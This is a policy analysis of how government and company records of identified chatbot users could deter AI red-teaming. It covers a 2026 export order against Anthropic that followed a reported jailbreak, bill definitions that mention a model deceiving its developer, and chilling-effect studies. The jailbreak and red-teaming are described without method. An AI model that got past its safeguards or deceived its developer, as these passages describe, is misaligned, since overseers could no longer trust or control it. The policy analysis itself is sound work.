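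Judge Stein upheld the order for the 20 million chats in January 2026, and OpenAI says it complied. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought that the removal of personal details, the limited sample and the confidentiality rules protected their privacy well enough. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Prosecutors who wanted to apply the third-party doctrine to chatbots would make much the same argument. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered.

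The chats went to the publishers' lawyers and consultants, who had to keep them confidential. This did not give the government any user records. But the preservation order kept chats that users believed they had deleted, and investigators could have demanded those. OpenAI said it could use the stored data only to meet legal obligations, and complying with a search warrant is one. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *The Surveillance State* argues that the third-party doctrine should not apply to an archive that exists because a court ordered it, and that the government should need a specific warrant to search one.

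Investigators can also stop a company from deleting an account's data. Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency can ask the company to preserve the data for 90 days while the agency applies for a subpoena or warrant. No judge has to approve the request, and the company discloses nothing at that stage. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

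Even if nobody requests them, a red-teamer's chats may be kept longer than other people's. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies of five major chatbots and found that providers can keep staff-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and may keep safety scores for seven years. Prompts that try to break a model's safeguards are among the most likely to be flagged and reviewed, so deleting a chat may not remove a tester's most sensitive work.

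### When a company contacts the police

A company can also go to the police on its own initiative. The Stored Communications Act allows it to disclose a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. In the second part of his study, Christakis (2026) found that the criteria companies use, the number of referrals they make and their error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

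He discusses a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the shooting at Florida State University, and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into ChatGPT's alleged role in the university shooting. Cases like this give companies a reason to report more, because a missed threat can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit, while a mistaken referral mostly harms the user.

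A tester who checks whether a chatbot would help plan a shooting has to write like someone planning one, and a reviewer may mistake the test for a real threat. If the company has verified her identity, it can include her real name in a referral to the authorities. Trusted access could help by showing the reviewer that the account belongs to a vetted researcher.

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit that makes the reports available to police. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, compared with the 766 ordinary government requests for user data it received. Most of the reports presumably have nothing to do with research. But for someone testing a model's child-safety safeguards, such a report is the most likely way for their account details to reach the police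 without any prior suspicion.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government went from asking about AI users to deciding who could use a model. The dispute began with a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about. The concern was that the jailbreak gave access to hacking capabilities the model's safeguards should have blocked. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing access for everyone.

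On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which his department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models, wherever that person was. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

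Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. At first, White House officials told WIRED they would allow the two models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible.

After two weeks of negotiation, the department restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June for roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Fable 5 remained closed until 30 June, when the department withdrew all the controls. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported jailbreak. Lutnick warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

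#### Whether the order required identity checks

Neither Mayer Brown's account of the letter nor Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) mentions a duty to check IDs. The government did not publish the letter at the time, which helps explain why some users linked it to Anthropic's ID checks. On the available evidence, the order restricted access by nationality and left Anthropic to decide how to comply. Anthropic complied by shutting down the models, which required no new records about anyone.

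If the order had lasted, Anthropic could hardly have reopened the models to US users in general without finding out which of them were foreign. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Some users would have had to prove their immigration status as well as show a passport, because export law does not treat permanent US residents as foreign persons. The government could also have learned names from licence applications, since a company applying to share controlled technology with a foreign employee normally tells the Commerce Department who that person is.

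#### Legal doubts

The letter relied on the department's power to control emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown doubts that either extends that far. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now.

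The order's reach was also new. The letter covered every foreigner, whereas the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to chip exporters, but about specific buyers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after they began, leaving open whether it had the authority to impose them.

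#### Lists of approved users

The partial reopening gave the government a record of who could use a frontier model, since it had to know which organisations it had exempted. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on the same day produced a similar list. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the new models to a small group of partners. It said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Lau and colleagues report that the White House vetted the partners.

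These lists are the clearest US examples of a government keeping records about access to frontier models. As far as published accounts show, they named organisations rather than individual users and contained no prompts. Independent red-teamers would not have appeared on either list, but they also could not have tested the models.

### Duties to identify customers

The other way for a government to get records is to require companies to create them. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, make businesses verify their customers' identities and keep records of them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for US companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and keep the records for two years after an account closed. The companies would have held the records themselves, and officials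 could have demanded them.

A second part of the proposal would have required the company to report a foreign customer's name and training run to the department if the customer rented enough computing power to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind this reporting duty.

The proposal mattered more to foreign researchers who rent processors to run open-weight models, because a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for computing would link a verified name to the machine they use. It did not cover people who only typed prompts into a chatbot.

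China's identity rules already cover AI services. Its Cybersecurity Law requires users to give their real identity for services such as messaging and publishing online, and requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Rules from 2023 on software that generates text, images or sound require providers to verify users' identities before letting them publish. Users usually prove their identity with a mobile number, which the phone company has already linked to an identity document.

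The first draft of China's 2023 measures on generative AI contained its own real-name requirement. The final version dropped it, but China's general real-name laws still apply. The measures forbid providers from unlawfully keeping identifiable prompts or sharing them. If a provider finds someone using its service illegally, the measures also require it to act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. A jailbreak that gets a model to produce banned political content could trigger these duties, whatever the tester's purpose.

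Under ordinary real-name registration in China, the company holds the identity record, though police have broad powers to obtain it. Under the national online identity service, which began operating under formal rules in July 2025, the police ministry holds the record. A person registers on a platform run by this ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, and receives a number and a digital certificate to use on websites. A website can then confirm that the user is real without seeing her name, so the company learns less about her. Use of the service is officially voluntary.

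The main US federal bills place their duties on AI developers. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Its table of contents has no heading on customer identification or user records. The closest section is on voluntary reporting about AI adoption and use, and is grouped with provisions on labour market research.

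Red-teaming results could still have reached the government under the draft. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which arguably covers a successful jailbreak. Such a report would describe the flaw, and the definition does not require naming the person who found it. A company might include the name anyway, particularly if it suspected misuse.

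The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (22 July 2026) drops that item from the definition. An incident must involve unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak found in an ordinary test would no longer count on its own. The bill also requires safety frameworks that cover matters such as risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. These requirements would give regulators more information about how developers manage risk, but they do not include a register of the people who use or test the models.

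## How a record changes a researcher's decision to run a test

Legal scholars have offered three main explanations of why people give up lawful activities: they fear that a court will make a mistake, they fear what others will do with stored information about them, or they do what people around them seem to think is proper. These explanations lead to different predictions about which AI tests an identity-linked government record would discourage researchers from running, and which protections would help.

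### Fear of a legal mistake

The standard theory of chilling effects in US law comes from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). It draws on Supreme Court cases such as *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Court worried that Alabama's libel law would silence people whose criticism of officials was true, because they might doubt that they could prove it in court or be unable to afford to try.

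Schauer argued that legal rules are imprecise, courts make errors and a defence costs money, so even someone who knows her conduct is lawful runs some risk of punishment. If she is rational, she weighs that risk against what she stands to gain, and she may avoid conduct that the law allows. *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney's (2022) critical review of the theory, lists prison, fines, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit as possible punishments. For a university researcher, that benefit could be a grant.

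On this account, a government record of AI use deters researchers because it makes a prosecutor more likely to see a test and mistake it for a crime. The effect should be strongest where the law is vague, and among independent testers who cannot afford a lawyer. It should be slight for a contractor with a client's written permission. A clear safe harbor should remove most of the fear of prosecution, even if the government keeps the record.

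Penney objects that people rarely make this calculation. They often don't know what the law says, and one review of research on criminal deterrence called its effects "modest to negligible". But most of that evidence concerns ordinary crime, and professional red-teamers have more reason than most people to learn the law on hacking. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people seem to avoid sensitive but lawful reading after they learn of government surveillance, even when nobody has faced charges for it.

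### Fear of stored information

Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, extended the theory to harms that do not involve a court. Penney explains that Solove had two effects in mind. The first is personal. Someone may worry that information about her will leak, damage her reputation or help a thief impersonate her. The second, which Solove compared to pollution, affects society as a whole. Collecting data on a large scale gives power to whoever holds it, and people may then avoid unpopular activities for fear of reprisals or of ending up on a watch list.

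A red-teamer with a clean record might still not know what an agency had concluded from her prompts, whether it had passed them to another agency, or who might read them in eight years. This would be a milder version of what happens to the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who struggles to find out what crime he is supposed to have committed and what the authorities have on file about him. In *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'*, Solove (2011) answers the common claim that law-abiding people have nothing to hide by arguing that Kafka is a better comparison than Orwell.

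If Solove is right, a government record would discourage some plainly legal tests. Researchers would be most likely to avoid tests that look worst out of context, such as attempts to get a chatbot to praise terrorists or produce sexual material. A safe harbor against prosecution would only partly help, because an official could still use the record in a visa decision or a background check. Limits on how long the government keeps the record and who may use it should help more.

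The size of the effect is hard to predict from this theory. Penney points out that Solove, like Schauer, sometimes assumes that people assess risks before they act. But people's choices about privacy are inconsistent, and many who say they value it give it up for small rewards.

### Pressure to conform

Penney's own theory is that chilling effects are mainly a form of conformity. People who are unsure how to act look for clues in what others do or approve of. He draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but appeared to move. People who watched alone gave widely different answers. In groups of three, they converged on a shared answer and kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone.

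Surveillance increases the pressure to follow norms because someone may notice when a person breaks one. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) had already used social psychology in *The Conforming Effect* to argue that surveillance does more than chill speech. Penney argues that people under surveillance often keep speaking and acting, but become more cautious and less experimental.

A researcher who knew the government had a record of her prompts might keep testing but choose safer subjects. She might rerun well-known published jailbreaks and avoid unusual ideas that nobody had tried. Counting tests would not reveal the change. Longpre and colleagues heard of similar caution among researchers who feared AI companies.

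Penney also expects the effect to grow as the threat becomes more personal. In his "chilling effects curve", which he based on people's responses to hypothetical scenarios, a general statute has the least effect, surveillance has more, and a legal threat addressed to the individual has the most. A file under a researcher's legal name would presumably deter her more than a general warning that the government monitors AI use, and an agency letter quoting her prompts would deter her even more.

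The theory's weak point is that its prediction depends on whose norms the researcher follows. Conformity might make a newcomer bolder in a laboratory where everyone attacks models, but a student working alone at a university new to such research has no colleagues to reassure her. Penney accepts that conformity can encourage people as well as restrain them, citing online groups where abuse is normal. He also argues that laws can change norms by showing what society approves of. A safe harbor might therefore encourage testing partly by making the work respectable to supervisors and ethics boards.

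### A model of the decision

Penney does not deny that deterrence plays some part, and a simple model shows how the risks that concern Schauer and Solove combine. Suppose a researcher runs a test only if

B > p × q × L

where:

- **B** is the test's benefit to her, such as pay, a publication or professional credit.
- **p** is the chance that the test is traced to her.
- **q** is the chance that someone ever treats the test as misuse.
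- **L** is her loss if that happens, including legal fees and lost work.

Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as an indirect result of government action, so the harm can come from an employer or a company rather than directly from the state.

The value of q depends on how long the record lasts. Let h be the chance in any one year that someone treats the test as misuse. The researcher then has a 1 − h chance of getting through a year without trouble. If the risk is the same every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, her chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. So

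q = 1 − (1 − h)^T

No reliable estimates of these quantities exist for AI testers, so the numbers below are illustrative. The test is worth $1,500 to the researcher, and she would lose $100,000 if someone treated it as misuse.

| Situation | p | h | T | Expected cost | Does she test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account is hard to trace | 0.2 | 0.5% | 10 years | $980 | Yes |
| Record carries her legal name | 1 | 0.5% | 10 years | $4,890 | No |
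| Named record, shorter retention | 1 | 0.5% | 1 year | $500 | Yes |
| Named record, safe harbor | 1 | 0.1% | 10 years | $1,000 | Yes |

In the first two rows, q is about 4.9%. Multiplying this by the $100,000 loss gives an expected cost of about $4,890 if the test is certain to be traced to her, and about $978 if the chance of tracing is 0.2. The identity check changes her decision even though the test, the law and the chance of a misunderstanding stay the same.

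The check has this effect only because she was hard to trace before it. With these numbers, she stops testing once p passes about 0.31. A researcher who pays with her own credit card and works from home may already have a p well above that. If her p was 0.8 before the check, her expected cost was already about $3,900, so she would have decided against the test even without the passport scan.

For small risks, q is roughly the yearly risk h multiplied by the retention period T, so halving either one roughly halves q. If the record is fully traceable, the researcher breaks even at a retention period of about three years. As Christakis found, some chatbot providers may keep staff-reviewed chats that long, and a government copy could last longer.

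### What the public loses

The researcher weighs the risk against her own benefit, but most of the value of a good test goes to other people, who may pay her nothing for it. The company can fix the flaw, its users avoid harm, and other developers can check their own models for the same weakness.

Suppose that one test in fifty finds a serious flaw, and that fixing it early saves users $200,000. The average test is then worth $4,000 to the public. If the researcher stops because of the identity check, the public loses $4,000 on average, while she gives up an expected gain of only $520, her $1,500 benefit minus the $980 risk she ran before the check.

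In this example, the test would be worth running even with the named record, because its total benefit of $5,500 exceeds the researcher's expected cost of $4,890. She declines because she would bear all of the cost but receive only $1,500 of the benefit. An extra payment of about $3,400 would change her mind, so large enough bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they find, could offset some of the deterrent effect. Norton (2025) similarly argues in *Fear and Free Speech* that fear of government punishment harms the public as well as the speaker, because facts and ideas don't reach the public.

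The public does not always lose this much. If another researcher would have found the same flaw a week later, the discovery is delayed by only a week. A careless disclosure can even do harm. The loss should be greatest for unusual tests that few others would think of, and on Penney's theory those are among the first a cautious researcher would drop.

The public also gains when a record deters criminals. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, studied a similar trade-off in court. In his model, a lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts but also chills desirable ones, and the best rule is very different from one based on deterrence alone.

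A good protection for researchers would therefore reduce criminals' risk as little as possible. Shorter retention can cut a researcher's risk by a larger share than a criminal's. Suppose a swindler has a 50% chance of being caught in any year because his victims complain. Cutting retention from ten years to one lowers his total risk from almost 100% to 50%, while the researcher's risk falls by about 90%. A safe harbor can be more selective, since it need not reduce the swindler's risk at all if he cannot pass as a researcher.

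### When verification encourages testing

Identity checks can also lead to more testing. If trusted access lets the researcher use a stronger model and spend less time on refusals, the same project may be worth $5,000 to her instead of $1,500. That exceeds the $4,890 expected cost, so she tests despite the named record.

Verification can also lower h by showing an investigator that the account belongs to a security researcher. In the example, this would have to cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to about 0.15% for her to resume testing.

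A passport check for age brings neither benefit and only raises p. Even after vetting, a record can lose its context when it changes hands. If a company gives an agency the researcher's name and prompts but not her application to the vetting programme, the agency has the incriminating prompts without the explanation for them.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts a small chance of a large loss as equal to its average cost, but most people would give more weight to a possible loss of $100,000. Economists often represent this caution by assuming that losing a given percentage of wealth hurts a rich person and a poor one equally. Under that assumption, a researcher with $120,000 in savings would pay about $2,100 to avoid the risk in the table's first row, more than double its average cost. She would turn down the test even before the identity check. A large company could ignore the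 same expected cost.

Her decision also depends on what she believes about the risk, which may be far from the truth. A government record can deter a researcher only if she believes it exists, and that belief may deter her even if it is wrong. Fear can also persist after the danger has passed. If a safe harbor cuts the yearly risk to 0.1% but she still thinks it is 2%, she will put the expected cost at about $18,300 and not run the test. Publicity about how the safe harbor has worked in practice might then do more good than a further reduction in the legal risk.

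The yearly risk may also change over time. Investigators may lose interest in old prompts, which would make long retention less dangerous than the formula implies. But a new government could take a harsher view of research that its predecessor tolerated. For example, the US Justice Department could withdraw its 2022 policy on good-faith research while records made under it still exist.

If one investigation would cost the researcher $100,000 whether it covered one test or forty, the formula also overestimates how much each additional test adds to her risk. An identity check might then deter newcomers more than established red-teamers, who already have long records.

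The model also includes only two options, but the researcher could switch to an open-weight AI model or choose a milder test. It leaves out the discomfort of being watched, which on Penney's theory can change behaviour even when she expects no penalty. The decision may also belong to someone else, such as a university lawyer, who would have to deal with an investigation but would get no credit for a discovery, and so has good reason to refuse a test that the researcher would run.

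## What studies find when people learn they are watched or must give their names

Researchers have had two good chances to measure how the general public reacts to being watched or identified. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet data the agency collected. Researchers compared what people searched for and read before and after the revelations. From 2007 to 2012, South Korea made people prove their identity before commenting on large websites. Both cases help show how many people change their behaviour and for how long, though neither involved AI.

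### Google searches after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, journalists reported that a programme called PRISM gave the NSA access to data held by nine large US internet companies. Alex Marthews, a privacy activist, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, looked for an effect on searches using Google Trends, which measures how popular a search term is relative to other searches. They drew on a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and had independent raters judge how sensitive the terms were.

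According to the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, American searches for terms that might interest the government, such as "dirty bomb" and "CIA", fell by 5%. Popular searches and searches that might embarrass someone in private life, such as "abortion" and "herpes", did not show the same change. This suggests people were worried about the government in particular, since a general worry about privacy should have reduced the embarrassing searches too.

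The estimate changed as Marthews and Tucker revised the paper. The 2014 version, which VICE covered, put the fall at about 2.2 percentage points. Some readers took this to mean that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called that reading "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

The pattern across countries also changed. StatsChat described an effect in the United States but not elsewhere, while a 2015 version reported a longer-run effect on Google users abroad. The later result makes more sense if fear was the cause, because US law protected foreigners from the NSA less than it protected Americans.

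People may also have searched less about terrorism because they were busy reading about the NSA, a possibility raised in a news report reposted by Strategic Study India (2016). The Snowden story probably did not crowd out other searches by volume alone, since "Snowden" and "NSA" each peaked at about 0.4% of US searches on Bing. It's harder to rule out that the people who usually follow terrorism news had switched to this related story.

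Google Trends also can't show whose searches changed. A 5% fall could mean that one person in twenty stopped making these searches or that everyone made slightly fewer. The first would be worse for AI testing if the people who stopped were the few who knew how to find a particular kind of flaw.

### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for the same reaction on Wikipedia, where reading about terrorism is plainly lawful. He matched the terms Homeland Security listed under "terrorism" to 48 English-language articles, on topics including dirty bombs, suicide attacks and nuclear enrichment. Readers opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

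Because Penney took a whole category from an official list, he had less freedom to pick articles that suited his theory. But the list reflects what officials want to monitor, which may differ from what readers are afraid to look up. Penney therefore asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average answer was 2.62. Penney considers this noteworthy because it was higher than the answers to his other questions. It is still below the midpoint of 3, so the average respondent did not expect to avoid these topics.

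Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell by about 19% after the disclosures. To separate a sudden fall from a gradual trend, Penney fitted one line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it. The gap between the lines measures the immediate effect, and the difference in their slopes shows whether the trend changed. He repeated the analysis for several comparison groups:

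| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −34% | No significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | −24% | Growth turned into decline |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | −26% | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on domestic security | −19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | No significant change |
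| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | No significant change |

English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its traffic that month, so most of the 24% fall in the second row may have been unrelated to terrorism. Penney estimates the remainder at about 10 percentage points, twice the fall in Google searches.

The articles on domestic security make the result less certain. Penney chose these articles, which cover subjects such as the Department of Homeland Security, because he expected the same kind of reader to open them without fear. Yet their views fell by 19%. Penney calls this fall statistically insignificant in his text, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which researchers normally count as significant.

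After he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, traffic to the security articles had fallen by only 7% and traffic to the terrorism articles by 25%. The correction therefore widened the gap between the two groups from about 7 percentage points to 18. Both figures fit a chilling effect, but they leave its size very uncertain.

Other news may have made the fall larger. The Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013 probably sent readers to articles about terrorism that spring. If so, Penney measured the June fall from an unusually high starting point. His data also include only one earlier June, so it's hard to tell how much traffic these articles normally lose when summer begins.

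Penney acknowledges that the counts don't show which countries the readers were in, or whether those who stopped reading found the same information elsewhere or gave up on the subject.

### How long the effect lasted

Penney's evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the article on Hamas. During the war in Gaza in July 2014, readers opened it about 1.2 million times, compared with roughly 72,000 in a typical month. Because this spike came in the second-to-last month of the data, it raised the end of the trend line. Without the article, monthly views grew by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

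The war explains the spike, so excluding the article was reasonable. Still, the change in trend is significant only when that one article out of 48 is excluded, and the data end 14 months after the disclosures. Penney suggests that the effect could be permanent but says that his data can't show whether it is.

Preibusch reached a very different conclusion in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which measured whether US web users took more interest in privacy and did more to protect it between May 2013 and January 2014. Bing searches on privacy-related subjects showed no significant change overall, either immediately or over the longer term. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but returned to normal by the fifth week, and views of its article on privacy rose by 23% but returned to normal by the second. Interest faded even though the media kept covering Snowden's revelations.

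Few people adopted tools that would have hidden their activity. Tor conceals users' locations and browsing by passing their traffic through several computers. It gained at most about 15,000 US users, and its use was significantly higher only in the third to fifth weeks. Preibusch found no jump in use of Anonymox, a browser add-on that promised protection from government threats to privacy. The share of sampled Internet Explorer users who opened the browser's privacy settings rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, though some may have looked without changing anything.

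These results don't directly contradict Penney's, because Preibusch did not measure whether people avoided sensitive subjects. Someone can stop reading about dirty bombs without installing Tor, and avoiding the subject takes less effort. But if people had stayed frightened for a year, more of them would probably have sought protection. Both studies are consistent with a reaction that was short-lived overall but lasted longer among a small group.

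An identity check may affect people for longer than a news story because they encounter it when they use the service. But they may also get used to it. A tester who uploaded her passport in January may not be thinking about it by March, although the record still exists. The periodic re-verification required by the GUARD Act would remind her.

### What people say they avoid

In a Pew Research Center survey, about 87% of American adults had heard of the Snowden disclosures, and about a third of those said they had changed their internet or phone habits. Only 13% said they had avoided certain terms online. The one-third figure includes steps such as changing privacy settings or talking in person more often, which need not stop anyone from pursuing a subject.

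Writers are a closer comparison with AI testers because their work can require research into crime, war or extremism. PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 520 American writers in October 2013 for *Chilling Effects* (2013). According to its *Government Spying Causing American Writers to Self-Censor*, 85% were worried about government surveillance, but only 16% said they had avoided a controversial topic, and another 11% had seriously considered doing so.

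Most of the worried writers therefore did not report dropping a topic. Measuring only worry would greatly overstate how much work is lost. But 16% is a large share if each of those writers gave up something the public would have wanted to read.

The survey's main weakness is that its respondents all belonged to PEN, which campaigns for free expression, and the members most alarmed by surveillance had the strongest reason to answer. PEN America had about 3,800 members at the time. If none of those who did not take part had avoided a topic, only about 2% of all members would have done so.

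PEN America (2015) then surveyed writers abroad and reported that surveillance was causing self-censorship around the world. The Intercept (2015) noted that writers in liberal democracies were nearly as worried as those in countries with long histories of internal spying. This larger survey had the same weakness, since its 772 respondents in 50 countries had chosen to take part.

People with good reason to expect scrutiny do not always report changing their behaviour. In a telephone survey of Muslim Americans that Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* discusses, most respondents believed that the government was monitoring them, but few said they had changed what they did online, and about 77% did not know any other Muslims who had. The article suggests that some may have hidden their true reactions from the interviewer. This is a serious problem for such research, because people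 who fear a government record may also be afraid to admit that fear to a stranger.

Experiments don't have to rely on people's memories of what they did. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism researcher at Wayne State University, showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. She studied whether their willingness to voice an opinion depended on what they thought other people believed.

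Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. Being aware of it made these participants more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. The result fits Penney's theory that surveillance makes people conform rather than fall silent.

In this experiment, the people most comfortable with surveillance adjusted most to the majority. This is some evidence against the idea that people who trust the government have nothing to fear from a record. A security researcher who thinks identity checks are sensible might therefore still become more cautious about an unpopular line of research. But Stoycheff measured willingness to comment on a made-up post, and sharing political opinions exposes people to disapproval from friends, which privately testing a chatbot does not.

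### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea's law is a better comparison for the identity check itself. The government introduced real-name rules for political websites in 2003 and extended them in 2007 to all sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day. A year later, after people blamed online slander for a celebrity's suicide, it lowered the threshold to 100,000. Websites had to verify commenters' identities, for example by checking their resident registration numbers, which are similar to US Social Security numbers. The websites held the information, as AI companies and their contractors do now.

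The law was meant to reduce abuse, but a study by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). This figure suggests that many abusive commenters either did not expect punishment or did not care that a website knew who they were. It does not measure how many lawful comments people decided not to post.

Some abusive commenters may have moved to other sites. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that people posted abuse on foreign news sites, which South Koreans could read but the real-name law did not cover. Infopackets gives no count, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice was. Moving was easy, though, so people determined to insult politicians had little reason to stop.

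The law also affected people who had nothing to do with political abuse, such as customers who had to verify their identities before reviewing products on large retailers' sites. The stored identities attracted hackers, who in 2011 stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The records could therefore harm even commenters who completely trusted the government.

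On 23 August 2012, all eight Constitutional Court judges who heard the case voted to strike the law down. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, reported that they said it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) adds that the court found the law violated privacy and had little effect on anonymous defamation. The judges were weighing a harm to free speech that is hard to measure against a benefit that the regulator had measured and found to be tiny. The choice would be harder for an identity check that stopped many serious crimes.

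The court upheld real-name checks on election-period comments in 2010 and 2015, then reversed itself in 2021, according to the Korean law article *익명표현의 자유에 대한 비판적 고찰* ("A critical study of the freedom of anonymous expression"). In the election case, the court treated collecting and managing verification data as a restriction on users' rights, separate from the effect on what they say, according to its reasoning as reproduced in the database ElectionJudgments.

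Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution* that in 2022 the court voted 5 to 4 to keep identity checks on message boards run by public institutions. Of the rules the court considered, this one is closest to a government-retained record, because a public body runs the service that checks the user. But people can discuss the same subject on a private website without proving who they are, while a researcher who needs to test a particular AI model may have no such alternative.

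### What carries over to people who test AI systems

Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, argue that there is enough evidence that surveillance has a chilling effect for policymakers to move on to deciding what to do about it. The evidence makes it likely that some people avoid lawful activities when they think a government is watching, but it is much less useful for predicting how many professional red-teamers would do so.

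Red-teamers have more to lose by avoiding a subject, which is one reason to expect a smaller effect on them than on the general public. Someone who is merely curious about what a dirty bomb is loses very little by not looking it up, so even a faint worry can stop her. A red-teamer who avoids the subject may lose a contract or a publication. In the model of the researcher's decision, this larger benefit from asking would outweigh a risk that deters a casual reader. Unpaid testers, such as students and hobbyists, are more like the general public because they have less at stake. In PEN's survey, however, some professionals reported avoiding subjects that matter to their work.

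However, testers' greater exposure could deter them more than the 5% fall in Google searches suggests. An ordinary Wikipedia reader had almost no chance of attracting the NSA's attention by reading one article, whereas a red-teamer's prompts are the kind that interest investigators, and her name would be recorded with them. Marthews and Tucker note that openly watching one individual sends a stronger signal of government interest than mass surveillance does, which fits Penney's view that more personal threats deter people more.

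Testers also know how to avoid being recorded. Few Americans turned to Tor after the disclosures, but open-weight models are already popular among red-teamers. If many more switched to them, the largest commercial chatbots could be tested less even if the total amount of AI testing stayed the same. Testers who switched would no longer be testing the product the public uses, whereas South Korean commenters who moved to a foreign website lost little because their readers could follow them there.

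The subjects people avoid may also depend on why they are being watched. The articles Penney studied covered terrorism because the US government had used terrorism to justify its surveillance. By the same logic, a record meant to catch hackers should make people most nervous about asking about hacking, and one meant to prevent biological attacks should make them most nervous about asking about biology. Companies also most need outside testers in these subjects. A fall in testing that looked small overall could be large in these areas.

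None of these studies isolates the effect of a government keeping the record. The Snowden disclosures revealed secret government collection and companies' part in it in the same week. In South Korea, the websites themselves held the identity data. None of the studies involved a chatbot, which can collect far more detail about a person's purpose than a search engine or a comment box.

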